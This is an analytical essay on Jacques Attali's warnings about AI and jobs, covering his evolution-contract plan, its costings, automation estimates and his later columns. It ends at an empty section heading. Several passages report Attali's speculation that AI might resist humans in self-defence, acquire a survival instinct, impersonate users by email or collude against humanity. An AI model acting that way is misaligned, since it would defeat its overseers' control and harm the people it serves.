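# Jacques Attali on artificial intelligence and the loss of jobs

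## Attali's plan to pay the unemployed to train, 1984 to 2010

Jacques Attali, a French economist and essayist, has warned in recent years that artificial intelligence will take over much of the work of lawyers, translators, accountants and journalists. Born in Algiers in 1943, he taught economics in Paris, served President François Mitterrand as special adviser from 1981 to 1991, then became the first head of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. He places himself on the left, but he also chaired the conservative president Nicolas Sarkozy's commission on economic growth, which reported in 2008 and 2010. He has published more than 80 books. In *A Brief History of the Future* (2006), he forecast a world with a small mobile elite of "hypernomads" who live off their ideas and capital, a salaried middle class afraid of losing its place, and a mass of "infranomads" who move in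 search of any work.

Attali first proposed in 1984 that society should pay unemployed people to train and look for work, as if that were their job. He had ordinary mass unemployment in mind, and AI played no part in the original plan. It is still his main remedy, though his views on machines and work have shifted. In 2017 he saw the transition to new jobs as the real risk, and by 2023 he expected highly qualified work itself to lose pay and standing.

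Economists who study automation usually start with tasks, the separate activities that make up a job. An accountant enters invoices, reconciles accounts, chases missing papers and advises clients on tax. Software can take over the first two and leave the accountant employed. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, so a highly exposed occupation may survive or even employ more people. When machines take over people's tasks, demand for labour falls, which economists call the displacement effect. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because production gets cheaper, customers buy more or spend the savings elsewhere, and employers hire to keep up. Predictions of mass unemployment from AI assume that the displacement effect will be larger, or at least that it will come first. Attali's plan is for people who have lost their old job and whose next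 one does not exist yet or requires skills they lack.

### The evolution contract

Attali put the idea to Mitterrand in a note in 1984 and to the public in *Le Monde* ten years later. In November 2005, he and fellow economist Vincent Champain set out a developed version in *Changer de paradigme pour supprimer le chômage* (Attali and Champain, 2005), written for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank close to the Socialist Party. Riots had just broken out in France's poor suburbs, and the two men traced them mainly to unemployment.

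They complain that France treats the unemployed as having no status, because health cover, training and representation largely come with a job. Workers who lose their jobs can also lose their supplementary health insurance, and they lose access to training when they most need it. A woman in a threatened textile firm who wants to retrain as a childminder can get no help until the firm dismisses her, and a manager of fifty who resigns to take over a business gets no benefit. Among the unemployed, training goes to those who already have the most education. In 2003, 27% of former managers took a course, compared with 12% of those without the baccalauréat, the school-leaving certificate.

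Attali and Champain then divide unemployment into passive and active. Passive unemployment is a spiral of discouragement. Their example is a 48-year-old woman dismissed by a textile firm in the north, whose husband is also out of work and whose only support is an adviser with several hundred other cases. Active unemployment is a planned search in which the person takes stock of their strengths, studies which sectors are hiring, trains, and approaches employers. They argue that anyone who has done this properly knows it is a full-time activity and harder than many jobs. They conclude that society should pay for it because it also benefits everyone else by moving skills to where the economy needs them.

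Under Attali's plan, a person looking for work signs an evolution contract (*contrat d'évolution*) with a body that becomes their employer. The contract sets goals suited to that person. A coach works with them, and the budget allows an hour and a half of individual meetings a week. They then receive training tailored to their goals, with more for those who left school earliest. The training can include work outside a classroom, such as building a business plan or filling in for an employee who is away on a course. Meanwhile, they receive an income above the ordinary unemployment benefit.

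The plan depends on the other party to the contract, which Attali and Champain call the employer of last resort. When the contract ends, this employer must offer the person a reasonably stable job in the market sector or, if it cannot, keep them on the contract. It could be the state, a group of firms that combine their part-time needs into full-time posts, or a social enterprise that hires people who have difficulty finding work. As a model, they cite the steelmaker Arcelor, which had 200 posts to cut and found the workers profitable work in building and document storage instead of dismissing them.

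The economic reasoning resembles the case for making polluters pay. Unemployment is a cost that the economy creates and individuals bear. Moving that cost to the community gives the community a reason to reduce it.

### What the plan would have cost

Official statistics showed 2.4 million job seekers in June 2005. Attali and Champain reach 4.6 million, or 19% of the workforce, by adding people whom the official figure left out. The largest groups are 600,000 recipients of minimum income who had not registered with the employment agency and 400,000 people over 57 who were not required to look for work. Some of the other additions are generous, including 278,000 people who had already found a job and would start within three months, and 58,000 in early retirement. The total is defensible as a count of people without proper work, but not all of them would have needed a coach.

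France was then spending 4.2% of GDP, about 65 billion euros a year, on employment policy: benefits, relief on employers' contributions, subsidised jobs and support schemes. Attali and Champain put the cost of their reform at 4% of GDP at most, even if everyone joined at once. Their own upper figures come to more than that when converted at the rate they use, about 15.5 billion euros per point of GDP.

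| Item | Upper cost (billion euros) | Share of GDP as printed | Share at 15.5 billion a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income for contract holders | 54 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Coaching | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Training | about 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Total | about 70 | 4% | 4.5% |

The slip is in the first line, and it makes the plan look slightly cheaper than existing policy, when it would cost slightly more. The comparison with 4.2% also makes the plan look cheaper than it is, because the reform would not have replaced all the existing spending. Attali and Champain concede that they still have to find 1.5% of GDP, or 22 billion euros, and propose to get it by giving up tax cuts that the governing majority had promised. With the total corrected to 70 billion, the gap is nearer 30 billion.

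The plan was to pay participants a modest income, the minimum wage on average. Spread over 4.6 million people, 54 billion euros a year comes to about 980 euros a month each, only slightly more than the average unemployment benefit in 2003, which was around 960 euros before deductions. People who drew little or no benefit would have gained the most.

The plan's estimated cost of 4.5% is a ceiling. Attali and Champain expected to phase the contract in over several years, and to have fewer people to cover by the time it reached everyone. They also expected growth to cover part of the cost. If the activity created came to only half of the roughly 40 billion euros paid out in incomes, GDP would rise by 20 billion. They say openly that they did not base this figure on an elaborate model, and it is best read as a hope.

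### Abolishing unemployment or renaming it

In the title of their 2005 note, Attali and Champain promise to abolish unemployment, and in the text they give a time frame of five years. They write that treating job search as an activity would amount to abolishing unemployment, because every job seeker would then have an employer. The obvious objection is that, on that reading, unemployment would fall to zero once the last contract was signed, even if nobody had found a real job.

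Attali and Champain answer that an employer of last resort would work hard to move people into productive jobs in the market sector, because it pays for everyone it fails to place. On their upper figures, that is roughly 15,000 euros per person per year. They insist that they do not want public employment to be a permanent destination. France was already paying for its unemployed and had not placed them, but the unemployment insurance fund paid the benefits, while the state and local authorities paid for the measures that might have shortened people's time on them. Attali and Champain wanted the fund to help pay for the contracts, and wanted towns or groups of towns to run them and answer to voters for the results.

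I would not call this mere relabelling, then, had the authors fixed an end date.

A person who cannot be placed in a job stays on the contract. When there are vacancies, better coaching and training could move many people off it. In a slump, or in a trade where machines had permanently eliminated the jobs, the contract would become a decent income with courses attached. That would be better than passive unemployment, but it would not end unemployment.

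Two other French economists, Cahuc and Kramarz (2004), had taken up the same problem a year earlier in *De la Précarité à la Mobilité* and promised less. They start from job turnover. Every working day about 30,000 people in France leave a job and about as many start one, and each year roughly 15% of jobs disappear and a similar number appear. Turnover is much the same in other rich countries, yet French workers are among the most anxious about their jobs. Cahuc and Kramarz blame this on how poorly France handles the move from one job to the next. More than 70% of hires are on temporary contracts, and people who lose a job are sent from office to office.

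They agree with Attali that the state should have final responsibility. They want a single public office that assesses each person on arrival and concentrates money on those who need it most, and they would fund it with a tax on dismissals. In return, firms would no longer have to find new posts for the workers they dismiss. A single open-ended contract, with severance pay that rises with seniority, would replace separate temporary and permanent contracts.

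Cahuc and Kramarz differ most from Attali on where the jobs will come from. They argue that coaching and training people, with the assurance of a job at the end, is not enough. They would open closed trades such as taxis, hairdressing and physiotherapy, which they expect to create hundreds of thousands of jobs within two or three years. Even then, they say, no system can guarantee everyone a job at all times, just as health insurance cannot guarantee a cure. Their position seems sounder. Attali moved some way towards it in 2008, when his commission's first report also called for opening the regulated professions. He and Cahuc had already co-written *L'avenir du travail* (2007) with six others, including François Chérèque, the leader of the CFDT trade union.

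### The commission's smaller version

*Une ambition pour dix ans* (October 2010), by the Commission pour la libération de la croissance française, revived the contract as Proposal 15. It kept the principle that looking for work is useful to society and deserves pay, but scaled back much of the rest. Joining would be voluntary. The commission called the contract open-ended in its summary but gave it a variable length in the proposal itself. The co-signatory would be the public employment service, the person's last employer or the local council, depending on the case, and the proposal did not require any of them to find the person a lasting job.

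The commission sorted job seekers into four categories by how far they were from employment. Category A, the closest, would mainly get introductions to employers. Category B would also get a skills assessment and moderate training. Category C would get long courses for new trades, personal coaching, short periods in firms and extra pay. Category D was for people who first needed help with housing, childcare or their health. The commission suggested starting with the 500,000 people furthest from work.

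This ordering makes sense if the people who lose their jobs to economic change typically have few qualifications, but it fits less well with Attali's later fears. A translator or accountant replaced by software would have a degree and long work experience, and might well have been placed in category A or B, with little retraining on offer. To help pay for the contract, the commission also wanted to lower the ceiling on unemployment benefit, then above 6,600 euros a month, or make it fall over time, which would have reduced the benefits of well-paid professionals.

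The commission's costing is more careful than the one from 2005. Extra pay, training and coaching come to about 11,000 euros per person per year, or 9,100 after subtracting what the state would have spent anyway. For 500,000 people that is about 4.6 billion euros. Against this the commission sets the savings from getting people back to work, about 16,100 euros a year for each additional job. To estimate the number of jobs it uses a simple formula for the share of a group that is out of work at any moment:

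share out of work = months without work ÷ (months without work + months in the next job)

Without the contract, people in the target group spend 18 months out of work and 24 in their next job, so 43% (18 ÷ 42) are out of work at any time. If the contract changed these figures to 16 and 30 months, the share would fall to 35%. The commission calculates that this would put about 116,000 more people in work, at a net cost of 2.7 billion euros. In a more optimistic case, with 15 months out of work and 36 in the next job, 229,000 more people would be in work and the net cost would fall to 0.9 billion.

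The report's main text gives a cost of 1 billion euros, but with different assumptions: unemployment is three months shorter and the next job lasts only five months longer. With those numbers, the commission's own formula gives a cost of about 2.5 billion. The formula also assumes that people who find work faster fill posts that would have stayed empty. Where vacancies are scarce, some of these people will take jobs that other applicants would have got.

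Attali defended the plan at a joint hearing of two parliamentary committees on 19 October 2010. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2010), he called the contract a fundamental novelty and said that money could also come from better use of the 27 billion euros France spent on continuing training. Michel de Virville, a member of the commission, pointed out that the Nobel prize in economics had just gone to three researchers for their work on matching workers with vacancies, which he said the contract was meant to improve.

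### Does training the unemployed work?

The savings depend on two effects, shorter unemployment and longer-lasting jobs, and there was already French evidence on both. Crépon, Ferracci and Fougère, in *Training the Unemployed in France* (2007), used administrative records to follow job seekers through unemployment and into their next job. They used differences in when people started a course to separate the effect of training from hidden traits, such as motivation, that distinguish people who enter training from those who do not. They found that training did not get people out of unemployment faster, but it did make their next job last longer. Longer courses increased both the time people spent unemployed and the time they stayed in their next job.

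That is half of what the commission assumed. If the contract lengthens the next job from 24 to 30 months but leaves time unemployed at 18 months, the commission's formula gives about 71,000 extra people in work instead of 116,000, and a net cost of about 3.4 billion euros instead of 2.7 billion. The contract also included coaching, which might have shortened the search, so this doesn't settle how well the whole package would have worked. Still, it suggests that training helps slowly, through better matches, and that a government looking for a quick fall in unemployment would be disappointed.

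France already had a scheme of this type, the *contrat de transition professionnelle*, for workers dismissed on economic grounds. About 60% of participants found lasting work within twelve months, at a cost of around 20,000 euros per person per year. The commission found this encouraging, though we cannot tell from the figure alone how many would have found work anyway. It also called the scheme a very partial version of its own idea, a right to training and a new job for every worker.

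The deputy Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier asked for the government's position on the contract, and the labour ministry replied six months later, in May 2011. Its answer, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 93006*, describes the proposed services as very close to those that existing schemes offered to dismissed workers, the long-term unemployed and unqualified young people. The ministry neither adopted the contract nor openly rejected it. It said that the president wanted to extend and align the support for victims of collective redundancies, but it did not address the idea that had mattered most to Attali since 1984, that a person looking for work should have the same status as someone with a job.

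## The threat moves from repetitive tasks to the professions, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016, two researchers at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, published an experiment in which neural networks devised their own encryption. This alarmed Attali, who responded by asking for a moratorium on AI research, according to an article quoted by the futurist Gerd Leonhard (2017) in *The Gradual Disappearance of Jobs*.

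SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain researchers teach AI to make its own encryption* (2016) describes an experiment in which a network called Alice encoded messages, another called Bob had to decode them, and a third, Eve, tried to eavesdrop. The researchers trained Alice and Bob together to communicate while keeping Eve out, without giving them a cipher. After about 15,000 rounds, according to ZDNet France's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bob read the 16-bit messages without error, while Eve got eight bits right, the same as guessing.

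ZDNet France also quoted Attali's reasons, from the weekly *L'Express*. He feared that such machines might decide to stop humanity for its own good, or might fight people in self-defence if they concluded that we would want to destroy them. The quoted passage does not mention jobs. In the article that Leonhard quotes, the argument about jobs is the writer's own. The writer sets aside the danger of hostile machines and turns to the "less dramatic hazards of a society without jobs". On this evidence, the 2016 call was about losing control of machines and was not an early warning about employment.

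The experiment was also a poor reason for a moratorium. As the Canadian news site Pieuvre pointed out, Alice and Bob encrypted their messages because their programmers had made secrecy the goal, and they had no motives of their own. Anyone can also design a cipher that they cannot break themselves.

### An opportunity, if managed well

A year later Attali was much calmer. Digital Watch's *Can we put artificial intelligence at the service of mankind?* (2017) reports that in his closing lecture at the Latsis Prize ceremony in Geneva, he raised the question of banning AI and answered it with safeguards. He said people must remain able to switch the machines off, and the machines must not acquire a survival instinct.

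Attali gave his clearest statement on work in *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain*, an interview given on the same occasion to Campus, the University of Geneva's magazine. He called the disappearance of many trades the most obvious risk of AI, then corrected himself and said that repetitive tasks would disappear. He thought this was "plutôt une chance", more an opportunity than a threat, because people would move to more interesting work. He saw the real risk as a badly managed transition. Managing it involved education, training and working time, which he said humanity had been dealing with for three thousand years.

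He was confident because he thought little of AI's abilities. He told Campus that AI had the computing power of a few thousand neurons, compared with a billion in the brain (the usual estimate is about 86 billion). AI could win at Go, he said, but it could hardly reproduce the intuitive, predictive side of human choices. If that was right, professions that depend on judgement had little to fear. Yet in the same interview he recommended AI for its expertise and mentioned a Hong Kong company that had put a robot on its board.

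Attali was less optimistic about jobs in the lecture, saying that innovation would create some new ones, but too few. When an audience member asked about inequality, he replied that mass unemployment was not inevitable and that the important thing was "to offer mass continued education". These two statements are hard to reconcile. If there are too few new jobs, training alone cannot place everyone. Either employers in existing occupations have to hire more people, or everyone has to work less. If the same number of people shared a tenth less work, a 35-hour week would become 31.5 hours, and either someone would have to make up the lost wages or workers would have to accept less. Attali said he would rather tax those who profit from robots than the robots themselves, and such a tax could pay for training or shorter hours.

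Attali still supported the principle behind the evolution contract. In an undated column, probably from about this time or earlier, he wanted to replace the permanent employment contract with a state-guaranteed training income for anyone who wished to change occupation. The training had to lead to a viable and useful job within a year, a condition missing from the 2005 plan. He did not explain what would happen to people who trained seriously and found no job.

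### The jobs he wanted to protect

Attali then began to worry about different workers. His column *Some jobs that we can never do without* is also undated, but it probably appeared in mid-2018, well before his 2023 warning about ChatGPT. His blog lists posts newest first, and the column appears below late-2018 posts on the yellow-vest protests and the end of the First World War commemorations.

In the column, Attali expects machines to take over the tasks of secretaries and factory workers. He thinks we may one day do without postmen, counter clerks in banks and railway stations, and even lion keepers, because there will be no more menageries. He writes that these workers will need help to retrain, but that the loss of their tasks is not in itself a threat to society.

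According to *L'impact de la révolution digitale sur l'emploi* (2018), 2.1 million French workers were in five threatened occupations, including secretaries and bank staff. Training had not helped French job seekers find work any faster, so a fifty-year-old secretary could reasonably have worried about finding another job.

Attali wanted society to protect and pay better three groups of jobs, and AI is a minor danger to two of them. People who care for children, in medicine or education, depend on taxes that governments find increasingly hard to raise. People who look after the environment will become scarce as the population moves from the countryside to the cities. He insists that technology will never replace the human presence needed to heal or teach, and he wants more money for nurseries and preschools. In the Campus interview, however, he had listed education among the fields where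 AI would reduce public spending.

He considers the third group, those who defend freedoms, the most threatened. It consists of lawyers, magistrates, journalists, and teachers of literature, history and philosophy. Software would automate the work of applying past court decisions, and AI would write news articles. The danger for humanities teachers is different, as people will see their subjects as less immediately useful. Attali values these professions for what they let a society do. A society can replace a bank counter with an app and still have banking, but without independent lawyers and reporters it loses some of its defences against power, and without philosophy lessons its people forget how to think about freedom, suffering and death.

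### How a profession loses its standing

Attali also argued that when a society wants to make a power disappear, it starts by proletarianising the people who represent that power, so that they lose pay, standing and independence. In his account, it first brings women into the profession, "cynically", because it can exploit them more easily, and it also discredits the profession. He believed that all three groups were already losing pay and independence in this way, but that so far only the defenders of freedom were being discredited.

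Attali's account combines an economic explanation with a political one, and the economic one is plausible on its own. A law firm that buys software to search case law wants to save money and does not have to wish the bar any harm. If the software lets the firm pay junior lawyers less, they lose out whatever its motive. The political explanation requires someone who wants the professions to lose power, and Attali does not name anyone who does.

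His point about women is weaker still. Women began entering law, medicine and teaching in large numbers decades before the software he feared, largely because they had fought for access to degrees and posts that men had denied them. Employers may well pay less for a profession's work once women do most of it. That would be discrimination, but it isn't evidence that anyone brought women in to weaken the courts or the press.

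The regulated professions that Attali's commission had wanted to open up include lawyers, as Champy and Déplaude noted in *Sagesse pratique, vulnérabilités et protections professionnelles* (2015). There was a good case for more competition, because rules that keep rivals out raise prices for clients. But opening a market usually reduces the income of those already in it, and by 2018 Attali was calling for higher pay and more protection for lawyers. The two positions can be reconciled, for instance by opening entry to the bar while paying more for legal aid, but he does not try to do so in the column.

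Software has not shrunk the legal profession since then. In *L'attractivité de la profession d'avocat* (2026), a study that grew out of talks with the national bar council, the Institut Robert Badinter describes strong growth in the number of lawyers but questions the profession's appeal. Lawyers could still be proletarianised as their numbers grow, and a crowded profession may be easier to squeeze. Testing Attali's claim properly would require following lawyers' pay and independence over time and separating the effect of software from that of competition and public budgets. The institute says a lack of knowledge about the profession hampers analysis, so nobody can yet say whether he was right about lawyers.

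### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

While Attali's warnings were shifting from repetitive tasks to the professions, economists were arguing about how many jobs machines could take. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had started the argument in 2013 by estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. In France, the Digital Society Forum (2017) repeated their time frame of ten to twenty years and their figure of 35% for the United Kingdom, and added the consultancy Roland Berger's figure of 42% for France.

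With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from official descriptions of how much each occupation needs abilities such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they classed those above 70% as high risk. The 47% is the share of American workers in those high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne did not forecast that all those people would lose their jobs.

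Critics faulted them for judging whole occupations without splitting these into tasks, as the French technology writer Olivier Ezratty notes in a review of job forecasts. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn analyzed tasks for the OECD in 2016, using a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Their figure for the United States was 9%.

A hypothetical example shows how most of the gap arises. Take 100 bookkeepers in an occupation that the model scores at 90%. Frey and Osborne's method classifies all 100 as high risk. Suppose the survey shows that 80 of them spend much of the week advising clients or training colleagues, while the other 20 only enter figures. The task-based method classifies only those 20 as high risk. Neither method accounts for the productivity effect or for whether an employer will find the machine worth buying.

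The OECD approach seems better, because people with the same job title do very different work. But both studies relied on judgements from 2013 about what computers could do, and splitting jobs into tasks does not correct those judgements. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% chance of automation, reporters 11% and lawyers less than 4%. Attali went further than the most famous pessimists when he put lawyers and journalists at the top of his list.

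Ezratty thought that innovation moved much more slowly than Frey and Osborne expected, and that their estimate might come true in 25 or 30 years. In *Robots* (2017), the economist Saint-Paul argued that technical progress does not benefit all workers at first but brings large gains over time. *Robots, croissance et inégalités* (2016), published in the IMF's magazine *Finances & Développement*, warned that robots could be deeply harmful to equality. The economist Philippe Askenazy and the machine-learning researcher Francis Bach titled their 2019 article "IA et emploi: une menace artificielle" (AI and employment: an artificial threat).

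### Ten workers and 43%

Some arithmetic helps to show what the disagreement was about. Ten people do equal amounts of work, and a machine takes over 30% of their tasks. Seven people can now produce what ten did before. If customers want no more than they used to, three are surplus. If demand grows, the number of workers needed is:

workers needed = 10 × (1 − share of tasks lost) × (1 + growth in demand)

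With 20% more demand, the firm needs 8.4 people. It needs all ten again once demand has grown by about 43%, because 10 ÷ 7 is 1.43.

Lower prices could bring that growth. If labour is the firm's only cost, the machine is nearly free and the firm passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 30%. All ten then keep their jobs if customers keep spending the same total amount. This might happen in some services, such as law, where many people who need a lawyer go without because of the fee. Newspaper readers seem less likely to read 43% more articles because articles have become cheaper to write.

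The speed of change matters at least as much. *Réinventer le travail sans emploi* (2017) gives the rule that employment holds as long as growth exceeds productivity gains, and uses 1.8% a year as a possible long-run rate for those gains. At that rate, output per worker rises by 43% in twenty years, and ordinary growth can keep up. If the same increase takes only five years, demand has to grow by about 7.4% a year to maintain employment. This is the strongest argument for Attali's view in 2017 that the danger lay in the transition.

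Even when all ten jobs remain, the work may get better or worse depending on which 30% of it the machine does. If the machine handles the invoices and filing, the accountants have more time for clients and may earn more, but if it takes over the work that required years of study, the firm can fill the same ten posts with lower-paid people.

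## The warning after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

By March 2023, Attali expected machines to take over much of the work that requires years of study. The American company OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, four months earlier and had just added a stronger model, GPT-4. Attali's *Chat GPT 25* (2023), a column in the business daily *Les Echos* on 31 March, begins with him asking ChatGPT for the world's three main problems and three main advances in 2050. Within seconds, it gave a well-organised answer that listed climate change, epidemics and cybercrime as the problems, and placed the advances in space, health and the control of greenhouse gases.

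Attali wrote that the software was not yet creative or really useful, but that it was progressing fast because it learned from everything it did. His explanation was not quite right. A model like GPT-4 does not change while people use it, and its maker trains each new version separately, sometimes partly on users' conversations. But he was right that progress was fast, which his warning depends on.

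### Which jobs go first

Attali expects lawyers, translators, accountants, financial analysts and journalists to be most at risk, and "very soon". Consultants of all kinds, engineers, architects, video game designers and software makers come next. He gives no dates. Later still, he suggests, with "perhaps" version 25, anyone could produce novels, films or music on demand and have software invent other software.

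He doesn't explain the order. It would make sense if he was thinking of people who mostly turn documents into other documents, whereas an architect is responsible for whether a building stands up. But software makers also produce text, and a computer can check much of that text by running it. Programming became one of the first skilled activities that companies handed to AI on a large scale.

In his earlier column on jobs that society cannot do without, Attali described lawyers and journalists as in danger because they defend freedom. He also included artists, whom AI "could pretend to replace". By 2023 he had dropped the word "pretend" and added accountants and financial analysts, whose work has no particular connection to defending freedom. The threat no longer depended on anyone wanting to weaken these professions. He writes that technical progress will "once again" proletarianise highly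 qualified activities.

He explains no further. The "once again" presumably refers to the skilled craftsmen whom factory machines undercut. The same thing could happen to a profession. For example, a translator might do 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word and earn 250 euros. With a machine draft to correct, she might get through 5,000 words, but her clients would know this and pay 4 cents. She would then earn 200 euros, have to find twice as much text to fill her day, and do work that an agency could more easily give to a beginner. Employment statistics would still count her as employed. Attali does not distinguish this from outright replacement, which would appear in those statistics as lost jobs.

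### A quarter of work is not a quarter of jobs

The column's one statistic is that generative AI could very soon replace a quarter of all jobs in the United States and Europe. Attali attributes this to "recent studies" but names none. The French original has "un quart des emplois", so if "jobs" is a mistake, the English translation did not introduce it.

The most likely source is a report by Jan Hatzius and other economists at Goldman Sachs, dated 26 March 2023, five days before the column. They estimated that generative AI could do up to a quarter of current work in the United States and Europe. The number, places and timing match, but nothing in the column confirms the link.

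Goldman's economists broke occupations into tasks, judged which of these AI could do, and added up the results. They also found that two-thirds of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to some degree, as Lamy (2026) recalls in *L'IA et la fin de la « valeur travail »*. The two figures together give a rough idea of what happens inside a job. If AI can do 25% of all work and that work is spread over 67% of jobs, it can do about 37% of the average exposed job:

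25 ÷ 67 ≈ 0.37

That leaves 63% of the job for a person. A quarter of jobs would disappear only if employers used AI for everything it could do, combined the remaining tasks into fewer jobs, and sold no more than before.

The bank's economists estimated that AI would replace 7% of American workers and assist 63%. They assumed that it would replace a worker only if it could do at least half of the job, giving more weight to harder and more important tasks, and would otherwise assist the worker. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a lower one would raise the share of workers replaced. Still, if this was Attali's source, he more than tripled its estimate of jobs lost.

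Lamy, who teaches at ESCP Business School, also misstates the report, writing that AI could affect the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs in Europe and the United States. The report's figure, also in full-time equivalents, was an extrapolation to the whole world. The United States, the European Union and Britain together have only about 400 million people in work, so 300 million would be three-quarters of the total.

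In a chart of published estimates that includes Goldman's, the French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor, 2026) separates jobs at risk from jobs that AI would augment, and marks the studies that don't make this distinction. In the International Labour Organization's 2025 figures, as Lamy reports them, AI could replace about 5% of jobs in developed countries and transform nearly one in four worldwide. Someone who remembered only the second figure could easily make Attali's mistake.

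### Better assistants for those who can pay

Attali also expects everyone to have an AI assistant for intellectual and artistic work, with some people using their money to buy a better one. This would suit the elite "hypernomads" of his 2006 forecast. A large law firm can pay for a system that searches all its past cases, but a lawyer working alone probably can't. If the better assistant brings in more clients, the firm can afford a still better one the next year, widening the gap between them.

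However, a model that costs a great deal to train costs little to copy, so its maker has good reason to sell it cheaply to millions of people. A cheap assistant may narrow the gap in skill between an average writer and a good one. That would reduce inequality between them but hurt the good writer, whose higher pay depended on the difference. Attali's fears about assistants and about the professions are therefore in tension, because expensive assistants would protect those who can buy them, while cheap ones would spread a scarce skill and lower its price.

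### A charter he expected nobody to adopt

The last part of *ChatGPT 25* turns from work to the control of AI. Attali imagines software that acts on its own initiative, writing emails in your style from your mailbox, or from a head of government's, to give orders or reveal secrets. He also imagines several AI systems joining forces against humanity. He asks for a "truly global charter" that would recognise the hopes AI carries but forbid it to harm its "human authors". He adds that "naturally" we won't do this, just as we have not done it effectively for taxation, nuclear weapons or genetic engineering, unless we finally accept the need for a planetary rule of law.

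His model is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who set out three laws of robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. The story is about how the laws misfire. An expensive robot, built with an unusually strong rule of self-protection, receives a casual order to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous place. At a certain distance from the pool, the order and the rule of self-protection balance, so the robot runs in circles while the two men who need the selenium are in danger.

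A real charter would also have to define harm. If harm included loss of income, the charter would forbid much labour-saving software, including some that Attali would welcome in hospitals and schools. If it didn't, the charter would do nothing for the translator. Besides, it is her client who decides to pay 4 cents a word. Laws on dismissal, training or tax can apply to clients and employers, and a national parliament can pass them without waiting for a planetary rule of law.

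Attali is probably too pessimistic about treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has not disarmed the powers that already had nuclear weapons, but only nine countries have them today. The charter is consistent with the moratorium he wanted in 2016 and the off switch he insisted on in 2017, since all three were meant to keep machines under human control.

In the column, Attali proposes nothing for people who lose their work, neither training nor an income nor shorter hours. This is odd, even given how little fits in a newspaper column, because he had been arguing for the evolution contract since 1984.

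### The hammer and the economy of life

Attali makes much less of AI in another column, which is undated. He says it is fashionable to claim that AI will change history more than any earlier innovation, and he replies with a list of other inventions that changed the world, among them fire, the wheel, printing, the steam engine and the telephone. He compares AI to a hammer, which people can use to build or to destroy.

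He presents AI here as the latest stage in forecasting, after farmers, augurs and meteorologists. He says it predicts breakdowns or changes in what customers want, but cannot foresee a major break with the past. That describes the software a retailer uses to plan its stock, but explains little about a system that drafts contracts, which had worried him in *ChatGPT 25*. Such a system does work by predicting the next word, but lawyers have to compete with the finished draft it produces.

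Attali judges a use of AI by whether it serves the "economy of life" or the "economy of death". The economy of life is his name for activities that keep people well and protect the future. His examples for AI are better medicine, education, water management, renewable resources and democracy. AI that merely helps to extract more coal and oil, or to design more addictive drugs, foods and games, serves the economy of death. He used the phrase "economy of life" before ChatGPT, for instance in *A war economy at the service of an economy of life* (2022). In *Sound the alarm*, an undated column, he argues that moving production and consumption into the economy of life could reconcile the short term with the long term without reducing the purchasing power of the working classes.

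The test is a poor guide to what happens to jobs. A hospital that uses translation software so a doctor can talk to a patient at night serves the economy of life, but it also needs interpreters less. An online casino serves the economy of death even if it employs fifty translators.

It would also be hard to apply, because people can use the same general-purpose model to plan a vaccination campaign and to design an addictive game. Someone would have to check each use customers make of it, and Attali does not say who. He wants transparency at every stage and competent checks and balances, because he does not trust "Panglossian technologists", their employers or the financial markets to decide.

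The economy of life is more helpful as a guide to where displaced workers might go. It includes care and teaching, though the jobs would appear only if voters agreed to pay for them.

### What he said in 2026

By 2026 Attali was warning about jobs again, though he distanced himself from people who predict the end of work. He opened one column that year with the "prophets of collapse" who appear before every great change, and he included those who announce the end of work among them. In a mid-2026 column on politicians, however, he wrote that astonishing technologies were "severing our connection to reality and work". That autumn, in a list of possible reasons to despair, he wrote that "AI seems out of control".

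Attali went into more detail in August 2026 in "Seven threats on which everything depends", which ranks automation by AI and robots fifth, after public debt, the global financial system, economic concentration and climate change. He says the upheaval is much faster than earlier industrial revolutions, which gave societies time to adapt, and that no training or retraining programme is ready for it. He still worries about a badly managed transition, as he did in 2017, but without the optimism he had then. His claim about speed is compatible with the hammer column, since AI could be no more important than the steam engine and still spread faster.

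His figures are again unreliable. He writes that, according to the OECD, four million jobs in France, "a quarter of the workforce", are at high risk of disappearing. France has about 30 million people in work, so four million is about 13%. He also says that, according to the International Monetary Fund, 40% of jobs worldwide will be affected "or even eliminated" by AI. The Fund's 40% is the share of jobs exposed to AI, including jobs that AI could make more productive, and he added "or even eliminated" himself.

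His remedy is massive training "for those in professions that artificial intelligence will not eliminate". The English is ambiguous, but he most likely means training people to enter those professions. *The 3 Major Threats of The Next 50 Years*, HEC Paris' summary of an undated talk, also reports his call for continuous, personalised education to prepare young people for future jobs.

In the August column, Attali does not revive the evolution contract or mention a basic income, shorter working hours or a tax on automation. The column covers seven threats in a page, so these omissions don't show that he has given up on any of those ideas. But the contract would have answered his complaint that no programme is ready, and it would have settled what people live on while they train, a question that "massive training" leaves open.

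It would also have forced him to state the cost. A year on the contract for each of his four million workers would cost 44 billion euros at his commission's 2010 figure of about 11,000 euros per person, before adjusting for inflation. If the jobs disappeared evenly over ten years, that would be 4.4 billion a year, slightly less than the commission wanted to spend on its first 500,000 people. Over two years it would be 22 billion a year, yet he begins the same column by demanding massive cuts in French public spending.

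## What economists have answered and measured

Economists do not seem to have answered Attali by name on AI and jobs, but they disagree about the wider claim that AI will take over much skilled work. In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists what AI would do to the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer.

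### Why many economists expect new jobs

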